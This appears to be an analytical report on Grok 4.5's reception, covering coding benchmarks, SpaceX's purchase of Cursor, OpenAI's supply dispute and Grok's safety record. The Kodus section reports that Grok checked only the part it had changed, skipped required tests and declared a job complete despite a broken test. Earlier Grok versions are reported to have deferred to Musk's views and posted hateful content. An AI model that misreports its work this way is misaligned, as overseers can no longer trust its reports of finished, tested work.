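Osmani said the model's coding ability matched what he had seen himself, but most of his examples came from other people, including paradox460. He also cited Gene Kim, a well-known writer on software development, who got "noticeably better output" from Grok on an advanced engineering task, though the model also "hallucinated a few Python errors". Osmani did not describe the task or say what the output was better than. It is also unclear whether Grok wrote faulty Python or reported errors that did not exist.

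The best-known developer to report good results was Matt Holt, who created the Caddy web server. Holt had built an iPhone app that works as a bicycle computer, and wrote on Hacker News that Grok did best of the three models he tried. It sometimes made mistakes, but he was surprised by how much it could work out without detailed instructions. Holt is not an iPhone developer, so building the app with AI saved him months of learning.

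Osmani listed the app among the coding results that impressed him, and noted that Holt had chosen SwiftUI and Metal, Apple's own tools for interfaces and graphics. Holt wrote that Claude had given up and produced a web page, but that he had insisted on the Apple tools, so the choice is not evidence of Grok's judgment.

Unless he had early access, Holt was probably describing a version of Grok older than 4.5. He posted almost as soon as the thread opened, did not name a version, and said the work had taken "a few hours/days". Another reader thought they had seen the same story before. Several developers doubted what he said about Claude, and one said that Opus 4.6 had helped turn a medium-sized web application into a full iPhone app in about ten days.

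### The same apps from four models

TryAI, a company that offers access to many AI models, gave Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 the same prompts to build three small apps, each in a single file with no outside code. It ran each prompt once and allowed a second attempt only if nothing usable appeared on screen. *Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 tested* (Rocky, 2026) describes the results.

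The hardest app was an animated Rubik's cube with buttons to scramble and reset it. Both Claude models produced a working cube on the first attempt. Grok's first version had a title and buttons but no cube, and its second was clean and colourful. GPT-5.5 drew a single dark surface. All four models built a display of particles pulled towards points of gravity, and TryAI preferred GPT-5.5's visual effects. All four also built a playable version of the arcade game *Breakout*.

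TryAI considered speed and cost to be Grok's real advantages. It measured 110 tokens a second for Grok, 53 for GPT-5.5, 47 for Opus 4.8 and 28 for Fable 5. Osmani quoted his speed figure from TryAI, so it does not independently confirm TryAI's result.

The cost figures cannot be right for these apps. Rocky's table gives 0.002 cents per response for Grok. At $6 per million output tokens, that buys about three tokens. Even if the table meant $0.002, that would buy only about 330, far too few for a playable game. TryAI may have measured a very short reply. One critic in a separate Hacker News discussion asked for the cost of each finished app, which would have been much more useful.

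Other readers there objected to the single runs, the subjective scoring and Grok's second chance. Some also tried the apps and found a fault that a screenshot would not have revealed. If they scrambled Grok's cube twice, the button for solving it no longer worked. Osmani reported similar trouble with cubes he scrambled repeatedly.

### Visual work

BridgeMind was unimpressed by Grok's lava lamp, and Steve_adams_86, a Hacker News user, reported a problem with the interactive solar system in SpaceXAI's launch post, the demonstration Engadget had described. Clicking on the sun did nothing, and the next click on a planet moved the view to the sun.

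TryAI later had several models draw pictures, review their own work and revise it. According to IBM, Grok 4.5 made 1,349 tool calls, 65 per cent of them to adjust its setup, and the testers called the finished pictures "basically garbage". GPT-5.6 Sol produced the best pictures at the lowest price. Although drawing differs from coding, someone building a web page also needs a model that can look at its work and improve it.

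SpaceXAI seems to have recognised the weakness. Puter's *Grok 4.6 Review* reported that the company promoted the next model partly by saying its first attempts at visual and interactive work were better and less likely to need a second round of fixes.

### A bug that the tests missed

The most careful trial of the first week came from AkitaOnRails, a programming blogger who has given the same task to dozens of models. In *LLM Benchmarks* (2026), each model had to build a chat application similar to ChatGPT with Ruby on Rails, a widely used web framework, and write tests for it. AkitaOnRails read the code by hand and scored it out of 100 on eight criteria. A separate judge then scored it without knowing which model wrote it.

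| Model | Score | Minutes | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 97 | 18 | $7.00 |
| Opus 4.8 | 95 | 17 | $6.40 |
| Fable 5, first run | 94 | 24 | $11.20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 93 | 18 | $3.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92 | 17 | $8.70 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87 | 16 | $5.10 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 87 | 20 | $1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 85 | 18 | $10.00 |
| Grok 4.3 | 72 | 15 | $1.70 |

Grok 4.5 was a large improvement over Grok 4.3, which had produced an interface that did not respond at all. Grok 4.5 produced one that worked and wrote 28 tests that covered many possible errors. AkitaOnRails called the work "genuinely solid engineering" and put a Grok model in the top tier for the first time.

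The judge then found a bug in Grok's program that sent each of the user's messages to the language model twice. The program added the message to the saved conversation, sent the whole conversation to the model, and then sent the message again. This wasted tokens and slightly corrupted the conversation.

Grok's tests passed despite the double sending because they used a saved conversation that did not yet contain the new message, which never happened in the real program. Sol's program sent each message before saving it, and one of Sol's tests would have caught the bug. A developer who ran Grok's tests and tried the chat for a few minutes could easily have approved the code.

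Grok had only a small advantage in speed and cost here. It finished one minute before Opus 4.8 and cost 20 per cent less, although its list prices were 60 to 76 per cent lower. AkitaOnRails explained that such runs mostly reread cached text, between 5 million and 15 million tokens of it. At launch, cached text cost the same with both models, so Grok was no cheaper for the part of the job that used the most tokens.

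The scores are imprecise. The same judge found faults in GPT-5.5's older project that AkitaOnRails had missed, and the project's score fell from 96 to 85. Each model had only one run, so a gap of two or three points means little. The eight-point gap between Grok and Opus 4.8 is more convincing. In a blind comparison of Grok and Fable 5, the judge also preferred Fable, by 90 to 84.

### "Not the best at anything"

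AkitaOnRails advised against Grok because other models offered better value. Kimi K2.6 got the same score at a fifth of the cost, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored six points higher and cost less. The post also called Grok's run the second most expensive in the top tier, but its own corrected costs show seven that cost more.

On Hacker News, bashtoni had made the same complaint, writing that Grok was "not the best model at anything, and not the cheapest either". bashtoni said DeepSeek V4 Pro was much cheaper and performed about as well. DeepSeek was indeed cheaper, but it scored ten points lower on Artificial Analysis' main index.

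A product that is neither the best nor the cheapest can still be a reasonable choice unless a rival is both better and cheaper, as Gemini was on the chat application. In Artificial Analysis' coding results, none of the main rivals matched Grok's score for less money. A company would therefore need to try the alternatives on its own code, and comparing Grok only with Claude and GPT could make it look like a better bargain than it is.

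A low price per token doesn't attract programmers who stay within a subscription's limits, because another task costs them nothing extra. It matters much more to companies that run agents automatically and pay for every token. One commenter saw no reason to switch from a $200 monthly Codex plan, which already allowed generous use. Another said a $40 Grok plan covered only about eight hours of continuous coding a month in Grok Build, though that experience must have come mostly from earlier models.

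Osmani thought bashtoni's summary was fair, but still saw a place for a good all-round model that competed on speed and value. Latent Space was more positive and said Grok performed "very comparably" to the Opus and GPT models people used every day, though it didn't describe any task it had used Grok for. Its daily digest, AINews (2026), which monitored 544 accounts on X, said the launch emphasized "capability-per-dollar" over first place on benchmarks.

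### After a month of use

Programmers were still interested in Grok after launch week. On 17 August, Ruby on Rails (2026) reported that its community had asked it to add Grok to a new benchmark more often than any other model. Grok 4.6 was out by then, so the Rails team tested it instead of 4.5, and it finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

Accounts of Grok 4.5 itself after long use are much rarer than first impressions. The most detailed is *Grok 4.5 vs. Opus 5 coding comparison*, published by Kodus, which makes an AI code reviewer. Its author used both models almost every day, usually as closely supervised assistants, and often felt little difference between them. To test that impression, the author gave each model the same large job in August and left it to work alone. Opus 5, the newer model, ran in Claude Code, and Grok 4.5 ran in Grok Build.

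The job was to add a feature that records coding agents' sessions and uses their decisions in later code reviews. Grok worked for 1 hour and 8 minutes and changed 100 files, while Opus took 3 hours and 27 minutes and changed 174. Kodus estimated that the work would have cost about $20 with Grok and $194 with Opus at per-token prices, though the author had used monthly subscriptions.

Grok took shortcuts when it checked its work. The full code check failed, so it checked only the part it had changed. It ran eight selected groups of server tests, although the instructions required all of them, and it never opened the new interface in a browser. It then declared the job complete, although a syntax error had broken one of the project's automatic tests. Opus tested the interface in a browser and left the automatic checks passing.

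Kodus then tested both versions independently and found serious faults in each. Grok's version could change a programmer's settings so that an ordinary push no longer uploaded the current branch. It could also add unrelated files to a commit. Opus's version could process the wrong branch and trigger itself repeatedly. Both could leave passwords or other secrets in the saved records. Kodus would not have merged either.

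Kodus judged that Opus had come closer to a finished feature, but warned that one run per model was not enough to rank them generally. The author had hardly noticed the difference in daily use, where a person reviewed each step, and saw it clearly only when the models had to keep track of what to build and test on their own.

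## Analysts on Cursor and business customers, and what followed

Industry analysts wrote mostly about the commercial questions that a large company has to consider, besides code quality, when choosing AI tools for its staff: who will support the product, what the seller might learn from the company's code, and whether the seller will still want its business in five years. They treated Grok 4.5 as one part of SpaceX's bet on Cursor.

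Many of the analysts work for research firms that sell advice to technology buyers. Forrester's *Will Enterprises Ever Choose SpaceX’s Grok And Cursor?*, by Mike Gualtieri, ends by inviting clients to book a session with him. Such analysts have a reason to make the market look complicated, but they have less of a stake in SpaceX's share price than the fund managers reporters also quoted.

### What Cursor's data was worth

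Larry Dignan of Constellation Research wrote on launch day that Grok 4.5 showed why SpaceX had agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor. The model was much better at coding than earlier versions of Grok, but SpaceXAI had also made it three times as large as Grok 4.3 and trained it on hundreds of thousands of practice tasks, mostly in software engineering. To learn how much Cursor's data contributed, the companies would have had to train a second model the same way without that data.

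The benchmark results fit the idea that the data helped. Grok tied with GPT-5.5 as a coding agent but came seventh on Mercor's long assignments in banking, law and consulting, where records of programmers at work would help little. But the practice tasks could have produced the same pattern.

Cursor may not have given SpaceXAI anything its rivals lacked. OpenAI and Anthropic could learn from how programmers used Codex and Claude Code, as far as their customer agreements allowed. Gualtieri made a similar point about the posts on X, which he called "a genuine asset but hardly unique" because Meta and TikTok have at least as much social data. Cursor's data probably did more to help SpaceXAI catch up than to put it ahead.

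Cursor's customers could switch between models from several companies, so its records could show how the same programmer responded to Claude, GPT and Gemini. Such records may have been unusual, and they would be valuable to a company training a competing model. By August, this had given OpenAI a reason to worry.

HFS Research's *SpaceX takes market money and buys Cursor*, written for chief information officers, warned that SpaceX would learn how Cursor's customers coded and what they were building. It told readers to check whether Cursor's terms allowed it to share that information with SpaceX. The coding records that made Cursor attractive to SpaceX could therefore make Cursor harder to sell to banks or defence contractors.

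### What Cursor's customers were worth

Gualtieri's article appeared on the day Grok 4.5 launched but was about SpaceX as a supplier, not the new model. He thought a competitive model was by then the minimum for entering the market, since at least eight other developers had one. SpaceX's more unusual assets were its data centres, which it owned while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly had to rent theirs, and its rockets, which might one day carry computers into orbit.

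He listed four things SpaceX still needed to win large companies:

- a convincing idea of how a business would run on AI agents;
- a platform on which to build agents and then operate them;
- a sales and support organisation;
- evidence that it would stay committed to corporate customers, which he considered a hard sell for a company whose founder would rather colonise Mars.

Cursor helped most with sales. It had roughly 50,000 business clients, including companies that SpaceX's salespeople could not have approached without an existing connection. But Gualtieri called the client list "a foot in the door, not the whole house". Programmers adopting a tool they like is quite different from a board approving a platform for the whole company.

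Cursor also supplied part of the platform, because programmers could already use it to build software and run coding agents unattended. But it didn't supply the system a large company needs to coordinate agents in other departments, enforce company rules and let managers see what the agents have done. Gualtieri thought the purchase was mixed evidence of commitment. It showed that SpaceX was serious, but it attached a fast-growing company to an AI business still rebuilding after all eleven of Musk's co-founders had left. He advised companies to watch SpaceX as "a signal, not a supplier" until it had filled the gaps.

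Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, thought SpaceXAI wanted to make Cursor more popular with developers, and that Grok 4.5's low token price was one way to keep it competitive. But Su doubted that price alone would draw businesses away from the platforms they already used, according to NeuronFeed.

Su's caution about price looked sensible within a month, when OpenAI's price cut left Luna far cheaper than Grok. Grok was still much cheaper than the most powerful Claude and GPT models, so it kept a price advantage with customers who needed something stronger than Luna. It is impossible to tell from the timing whether Grok 4.5 prompted OpenAI's cut, because cheap Chinese models were also putting pressure on prices.

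### Grok 4.6 and the talk of a comeback

Grok 4.5 was SpaceXAI's newest model for five weeks. On 12 August the company released Grok 4.6, which it had trained for longer, partly on generated data meant to improve the model's reasoning and technical knowledge, according to Le Monde Informatique's *SpaceXai lance Grok 4.6* ("SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.6"). The price stayed at $2 and $6 per million tokens. For the first week, SpaceXAI again doubled the usage included with subscriptions.

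Grok 4.6 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort setting and five points above Grok 4.5. The coding results were more mixed. The technology site tbreak reported that Grok 4.6 was within three points of Fable 5 on two coding tests, CursorBench and FrontierCode. Grok 4.6 scored 65.9 per cent on DeepSWE, against 73 for Sol, and 26 per cent on Terminal-Bench, against Sol's 34.6. It beat Sol by less than a point on APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of office work. According to tbreak, VentureBeat concluded that the figures were clearer evidence of a large improvement over Grok 4.5 than of a general lead over rivals.

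That week, Axios argued in its article about Musk's comeback that price had become a decisive advantage with many customers. It quoted Sonali Basak, chief investment strategist at iCapital, who said a company could succeed without the best and most expensive model. Basak thought it mattered more whether AI would help the businesses whose profits had paid for it. John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, was less impressed. "I wouldn't say they've caught up to OpenAI or Anthropic," he said. Axios did not say whether either investment firm had a stake in SpaceX.

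Bada of Clubic urged readers to examine the launch figures closely, because SpaceXAI had chosen, compiled and published them itself. The warning was fair for the table as a whole, and especially for CursorBench, since the company that ran it was about to become part of SpaceX. But the Artificial Analysis score came from an outside firm, and it supported the claim that Grok 4.6 was near the top. The case for a comeback was therefore much stronger in August than in July, when Grok 4.5 trailed the best models on the same index by about six points.

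Musk promised Grok 4.7 within three to four weeks and predicted that it would "exceed all current models". Cursor was selling Grok 4.7 by November at the same list price as its two predecessors. By the end of August, OpenAI was already preparing Astra, a model in its next generation, GPT-6.

This pace makes it difficult to credit Grok 4.5 with anything that happened later. In November, data from Vercel, which hosts web applications, suggested that a model goes out of fashion in about six weeks. Ogouchi (2026) reported this for Clubic in *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*, but advised some caution about the numbers. If six weeks is right, Grok 4.5 would have faded in late August even without a successor.

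The same problem affects the best-known claim about adoption. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), written by the analyst Arnal Dayaratna in early September, argued that Grok had a better standing among Cursor's users than in the wider industry and had gained "meaningful adoption in Cursor". Dayaratna was describing Grok 4.6, three weeks after its release, and gave no numbers. Some of the early use must also have come from the doubled allowance. People may have tried Grok 4.6 because of their experience with Grok 4.5, but IDC offered no evidence of that.

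### The purchase closes

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, on 14 August. Anysphere's shareholders received 9.7142 SpaceX shares for each of theirs, on terms that valued the company at $60 billion, according to *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026). In its accounts, SpaceX recorded a purchase price of $42.5 billion, plus $23.4 billion in share awards that employees would earn by staying, an unusually large sum for retaining a team. The Next Web had argued in March that money could not rebuild xAI's research culture, and SpaceX in effect spent its money on a team that already worked well.

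Cursor added $608 million to SpaceX's revenue between the closing and 30 September, an annual rate of about $4.6 billion. PitchBook's calculation in April had implied annualised revenue of about $2 billion, and Reuters had put revenue from business customers alone at roughly $2.6 billion in June. These figures don't all measure the same thing, but that doesn't easily explain such a large increase.

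Cursor was evidently still growing under its new owner, which supports Gualtieri's view that its client list was the most valuable part of the deal. The growth is very weak evidence about Grok 4.5, because SpaceX counted Cursor's revenue only from 14 August, two days after Grok 4.6 came out. Cursor also earned money from customers who used Claude and other companies' models in its editor, and its sales had been rising quickly before it had a Grok model of its own to offer.

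SpaceX's shares closed at $137.92 on 30 November, 2 per cent above their price in the June flotation and 39 per cent below their peak. The share price also depends on the company's rockets and its satellite internet service, Starlink, so the fall from the peak does not show what investors thought of Grok. But it does suggest that the August comeback had not changed many investors' minds about the value of the whole company.

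### The argument about neutrality

Before the deal, a customer could reasonably expect Cursor to care little about which outside model they chose. Clubic argued in July that Cursor risked losing this neutrality. Gartner had already raised the issue on 16 June, the day SpaceX announced the purchase. In *SpaceX’s Cursor Acquisition Gives Its Enterprise AI Ambitions a Launch Vehicle* (2026), it told software managers that the deal gave Cursor money and computing power but raised questions about who would control its plans and which models it would offer.

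Cursor had never been entirely neutral among models. It already sold its own coding model, Composer, and it gave subscribers extra use of Grok 4.5 when that model arrived. Customers could still choose Claude or GPT, but the extra use gave them a financial reason to try Grok first. The purchase strengthened this existing incentive.

SpaceX could also make Cursor less neutral without changing which models it offers. Grok's weaker DeepSWE result in a common harness gave SpaceX good reason to adapt Cursor's harness to Grok. IDC saw this as an opportunity, because a company that develops the model and the harness together can improve both. A customer who prefers Claude might see it as a threat, because engineers tuning the editor for Grok have less time to tune it for other models.

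SpaceX's purchase of Cursor also risked driving away Cursor's suppliers, which might not want to sell their models through a competitor. When OpenAI tried to buy Windsurf, another AI code editor, Anthropic limited Windsurf's access to Claude. Everest Group's *SpaceX-Cursor deal amid the vertical integration wars* had called Cursor's reliance on Anthropic and OpenAI a structural weakness. Everest Group thought access to SpaceX's Colossus data centres would let Cursor build its own coding model and rely less on both companies. Grok 4.5 gave Cursor such a model.

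Cursor was already in trouble before July, and not every customer who left did so because of SpaceX. Futurum Group's *Why SpaceX-Cursor Works for Both* noted that the company Valon had publicly abandoned the editor in February, two months before SpaceX announced its option to buy Cursor. Futurum also described rivals trying to crowd out Cursor with lower prices.

### OpenAI leaves and comes back

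On 28 August, two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. It would keep existing models available until then but withhold new ones, including Astra. OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, and it chose the latest date the contract allowed.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) attributed the decision to distrust of Musk's companies. The statement said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI therefore could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its rules.

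IDC described the risk to OpenAI as distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. This can transfer some of the stronger model's ability without access to its internal parameters or original training data. Cursor produces a steady stream of such answers, covering debugging, code review and long tasks that use tools. According to IDC, Musk had acknowledged that xAI used OpenAI's outputs to train Grok, but nobody had accused Cursor of misusing OpenAI's models.

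OpenAI's statement did not mention Grok 4.5. But SpaceXAI had advertised that it trained the model on Cursor's records, so it had already shown that it would use them to improve Grok. That must have made the risk harder to dismiss, even if using the data didn't break anyone's terms.

OpenAI also had a commercial motive. IDC thought the withdrawal would help Codex, because developers who wanted OpenAI's models in an all-in-one tool would have one fewer alternative. Developers could still connect Cursor to OpenAI with their own API keys and pay OpenAI directly, but they would lose Cursor's single bill and its help choosing a model for each task.

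Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell, by then a SpaceX executive, played down the damage. *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition* (Hart, 2026) reports that he said OpenAI's models accounted for only 5 per cent of Cursor's AI traffic. Truell also applied the neutrality argument to OpenAI. He said that Cursor had been one of its first users and had trusted its platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business", as tbreak quoted him.

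The 5 per cent figure came from a company with a strong incentive to give a low one. Even if it is accurate, it can mislead because it measures traffic rather than customers. A team that uses Claude for most work and GPT to check the difficult parts would add little to OpenAI's share but might still be annoyed to lose GPT. However, the figure makes it hard to believe that many people depended on Cursor for OpenAI's models. It also implies a limit on how much Codex could have gained, at least from the developers who were still using those models in Cursor.

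French and Spanish writers took the customers' side. In *La guerre entre OpenAI et SpaceX s'intensifie* ("The war between OpenAI and SpaceX intensifies") (Rahmoune, 2026), a follow-up to its July article, Clubic presented Cursor as the victim of the feud between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A Spanish web developer was angrier, complaining in TIC's en la Web's *OpenAI le cierra el grifo a Cursor* (2026) ("OpenAI turns off the tap on Cursor") that OpenAI, which many had considered neutral infrastructure, had shown that it could shut customers out when their supplier changed owners. European law offered little help because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) pointed out, the EU's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider but not those who are cut off.

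IDC expected losing OpenAI's models to weaken Cursor and make it more dependent on Anthropic, but the models never disappeared. When its 12 November deadline arrived, OpenAI extended it, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reported that the agreement strengthened protections around how customers and SpaceX could use OpenAI's models and their outputs. OpenAI credited "important technical progress" by the two companies but did not describe the safeguards. The editor now offered the whole GPT-6 family, and Reuters reported in *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) that the deal would bring Astra to more developers and businesses.

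Clubic's July argument therefore proved half right. SpaceX's ownership did quickly put Cursor's range of models at risk, but the worst practical result seems to have been a wait of up to three months for OpenAI's new models. Cursor's revenue kept growing, though some customers may still have left over it, and the published figures end on 30 September, before the original deadline.

### Cursor becomes Grok Build

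On 30 November, while OpenAI's plans were still uncertain, SpaceX retired the Cursor name and called the editor Grok Build. The terminal agent already called Grok Build became its companion. Ehsan thought that developers had liked Cursor partly because it did not seem to favour any one model, and that the Grok name might make them fear being locked in. Musk's AI business had by then renamed itself SpaceXSI, and Truell, who now ran AI software there, said the company was "continuing to double down" on a choice of models.

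The product was renamed but changed little. SpaceXSI said that the code editor, saved sessions and outside models would work as before. Bonifacic (2026) noted in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that it kept the harness that had made Cursor popular, and the terminal version now used Cursor's agent software too. Some of the July test results are therefore out of date for customers, because Grok 4.5 had earned its best coding scores in the original Grok Build.

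By 2 December, Grok Build offered models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as Grok and several open models. SpaceXSI was also trying to win over its rivals' users. The terminal version could import settings from Claude Code and continue conversations begun in Claude Code or Codex, according to *Cursor更名Grok Build* ("Cursor renamed Grok Build", 2026) on the Chinese news portal Ifeng. Switching would have been much less attractive to those users if the editor had supported only Grok.

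SpaceX had also added a little of the platform that Gualtieri found missing, with Grok Bot, an agent for office work, and Grok Origin, a place for agents to store code. Neither provides the sales force, support staff and management software he described. A cautious buyer might also have noticed that the AI business had changed its name twice that year and the editor once.

### Renting out computers or keeping them for Grok

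SpaceXAI trained Grok on the same pool of computing capacity that it rented to Anthropic and Google. Axios had suggested on launch day that, as Grok's needs grew, SpaceXAI might have to choose between serving its own models and renting out capacity. Martin Peers of The Information had taken the launch as a reminder that SpaceXAI still wanted to sell its own AI.

SpaceX's accounts for July to September suggest that it did both, and that rent brought in far more. Its AI business took in $7.6 billion, more than nine times as much as a year earlier. Ehsan's figures do not separate rent from sales of Grok, but rent can be estimated from the contract SpaceX disclosed in May, under which Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, or $3.75 billion a quarter.

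| Source of AI revenue, July to September | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rent, at the contract rate | $3.75 billion | 49% |
| Cursor, from 14 August | $0.61 billion | 8% |
| Everything else, including Grok and probably Google's rent | $3.24 billion | 43% |

Cursor's share would have been about 15 per cent if SpaceX had owned it for the whole quarter. Even then, Anthropic would have paid SpaceX more than three times as much as all of Cursor's customers combined. Everest Group had said Colossus was "infrastructure without a business model" unless SpaceX could add compelling software. Anthropic's rent shows that a data centre can also make plenty of money by running another company's software.

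However, Anthropic's rent is revenue, not profit, and the figures don't show what SpaceX could have earned by using the same chips for Grok. A model that won a large share of the coding market might eventually bring in more than the rent. But SpaceX would have to give up $15 billion a year to try this, and Grok 4.5 had not come close to showing that it would pay off.

IDC suggested another reason for SpaceX to keep leasing computers to Anthropic. Anthropic had restricted Windsurf's access to Claude when a competitor tried to buy Windsurf, but it kept supplying Claude to Cursor after SpaceX took Cursor over. Dayaratna thought Anthropic's need for SpaceX's computers could plausibly explain this. If so, the lease helped protect Cursor's choice of models, and SpaceX could put Claude's availability in Cursor at risk by taking the capacity back. There are simpler explanations, such as the money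 Anthropic earned from Cursor's customers. SpaceX and Anthropic also had good reason to avoid a quarrel, since either could end the lease on 90 days' notice.

SpaceX planned to avoid the choice by building more computing capacity. Ifeng reported a target of 10 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027, around thirty times the power of Colossus 1, along with the launch of a first satellite for computing in orbit. Until SpaceX builds that capacity, Grok would still compete with Anthropic and Google for the same chips if demand for it rose sharply.

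## Grok's safety record in the coverage

Some people objected to Grok 4.5 for reasons unrelated to its price or coding scores. They distrusted the company behind it because earlier versions of Grok had praised Hitler and produced sexual images of real people, including children. Those failures involved a public chatbot and an image generator, but within a week of the launch, a security researcher also reported a serious fault in SpaceXAI's coding tool.

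### What earlier versions of Grok did

After an update on 7 July 2025, the Grok chatbot praised Adolf Hitler, denounced "anti-white hate" on X and called Jewish representation in Hollywood "disproportionate", according to an AFP report on Space War. It also began calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said its own instructions had led to the posts and that it had corrected them. Musk shifted some of the blame to users by saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", as PC Gamer reported.

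xAI released Grok 4 that same week. AFP's correspondent found that the new model looked up Musk's positions before answering some questions. xAI also released it without a system card (also called a model card), the report in which a developer describes a model's risks and how it tested for them. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted the omission with Musk's long-standing warnings about AI. The scandal did not put off every customer, and xAI announced a Pentagon contract within days.

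The second scandal came around the turn of 2026, when people used Grok to undress others in photographs. Bloomberg (2026) reported on 7 January that Grok was generating thousands of such images an hour on X. Two days later, AP News (2026) reported that Grok had restricted image generation after a global backlash.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into whether X had broken the Online Safety Act. Weatherbed and O'Brien (2026) of The Verge reported that Ofcom called the case "a matter of the highest priority" and that X could face penalties ranging from a large fine to a UK ban. Musk called the uproar an "excuse for censorship". In July, Osmani wrote that regulators in a couple of jurisdictions were still paying attention to Grok.

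Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now* reported that SpaceX warned investors in its May prospectus that Grok's "Spicy" mode for sexual images and combative "Unhinged" voice mode could cause the company regulatory and reputational trouble.

### How launch coverage used the record

In his Gizmodo article, whose headline called Grok "the World's Most Problematic Chatbot", Dellinger relied on the images and did not mention the Hitler posts. He argued that SpaceX had so far kept its reputation separate from Musk's, and that putting its name on Grok would test whether it could keep doing so. He did not suggest that the new model had repeated the old abuses.

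Axios's launch story quoted Musk's claim that Grok was "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors but did not mention Grok's safety record. Readers might have wanted a reminder that Grok 4 had consulted Musk's opinions.

Osmani wrote that the model had become markedly better and that safety was still part of the product, adding that "both are true at once." He mentioned the harmful content, the regulators and the users who would not adopt Grok because of its owner. He asked SpaceXAI to publish its safeguards and governance, and said he would then trust Grok with more than low-stakes work. He advised others to consider where their data and users were.

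Customers could act on this advice without deciding whether Musk deserved their trust. But its usefulness depended on SpaceXAI publishing something they could check.

### The model card

SpaceXAI dated its model card 14 July, six days after the launch, so the first customers had to choose without it. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) says its main purpose is to detail what the model can do, but it also reports a fair number of safety results.

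| Test | Grok 4.5's result |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests in six languages | Complied with 1.1% |
| Harmful requests using jailbreaks, tricks meant to defeat the safeguards | Complied with 0.73% |
| Child safety | Complied with 0.0% |
| Dangerous biology questions | Refused 97.9% |
| Dangerous chemistry questions | Refused 96.7% |
| Self-harm conversations | Failed to refuse or redirect in 0.5% |
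| Contentious factual questions | Showed bias in 20.4% |

These figures are encouraging, particularly on child safety, but SpaceXAI did not say how many prompts it used. A model that passes all of 100 tests could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent, compared with about 0.03 per cent if it passes all of 10,000. With every safeguard on, Grok also failed to refuse about one dangerous chemistry question in 30.

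The bias score, 20.4 per cent, is the weakest in the table, and it concerns the behaviour that had caused trouble in 2025. SpaceXAI counted an answer as biased if it favoured one side of a contentious issue or gave an opinion where the model should have stayed neutral. The company gave no scores for rival models, so readers could not tell whether its result was unusual. Its next card, the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, lists tests of honesty and sycophancy under the same heading but no longer includes one for bias.

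The previous card had a clearer structure for judging risk. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) was organised around malicious use and loss of control, and assessed dangerous abilities under the company's published risk framework. The Grok 4.5 card does not mention that framework and has no section on loss of control, although some of its honesty tests are relevant to that risk. SpaceXAI described the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry as "sub-threshold" but did not state the threshold.

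SpaceXAI's first version also contained a badly misleading comparison. It reported scores of 80.4 per cent for Grok and zero for Opus 4.8 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Opus had refused the tasks, as SpaceXAI explained in a footnote, while Grok had run without its usual safeguards, so the chart did not show which model was more capable. On 20 July SpaceXAI issued a revision that used Anthropic's figure for Opus without safeguards, 78.1 per cent. It also added Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both of which scored higher than Grok.

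SpaceXAI first wrote that two multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge ran with safeguards on. In the revision, it wrote that the biology and chemistry tests ran without safeguards unless otherwise stated, but the scores, 90.9 and 87.3 per cent, did not change. Either one description was wrong or the safeguards had made no difference to the scores.

The revision seems to have introduced an error too. Grok's reported score on DeepSearchQA, a test of online research, fell from 85.3 to 38.4 per cent and Opus's from 84.8 to 40.7. The new figures match their scores on RelBench, an unrelated test of predictions from databases, so someone probably copied them into the wrong place. This suggests that SpaceXAI did not check the document very carefully, though the error has nothing to do with safety.

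SpaceXAI credited outside firms with several of the coding and office results but named no outside tester for the safety results. The published refusal rates are therefore self-reported, although SpaceXAI did use some public safety tests, such as one on virology.

### Whether Grok 4.5 escaped government review

Dellinger hedged his guess that Grok 4.5 had "skated right through" federal scrutiny, and the government had not announced any restriction on Grok. But his wording implies that every new model had to pass a review, and there was no such general requirement.

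On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order telling several agencies to set up a voluntary testing protocol for new models. A White House official later told Axios that the order ruled out any mandatory licence or clearance before release. AlgeriaTech, a fairly weak source for American policy, reported that the government could designate a powerful system a "covered frontier model" and request tests, and that GPT-5.6 was the first to go through this process.

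The government had put considerable pressure on two companies. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw them. Fable 5 was generally available again by the time Grok 4.5 came out. Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

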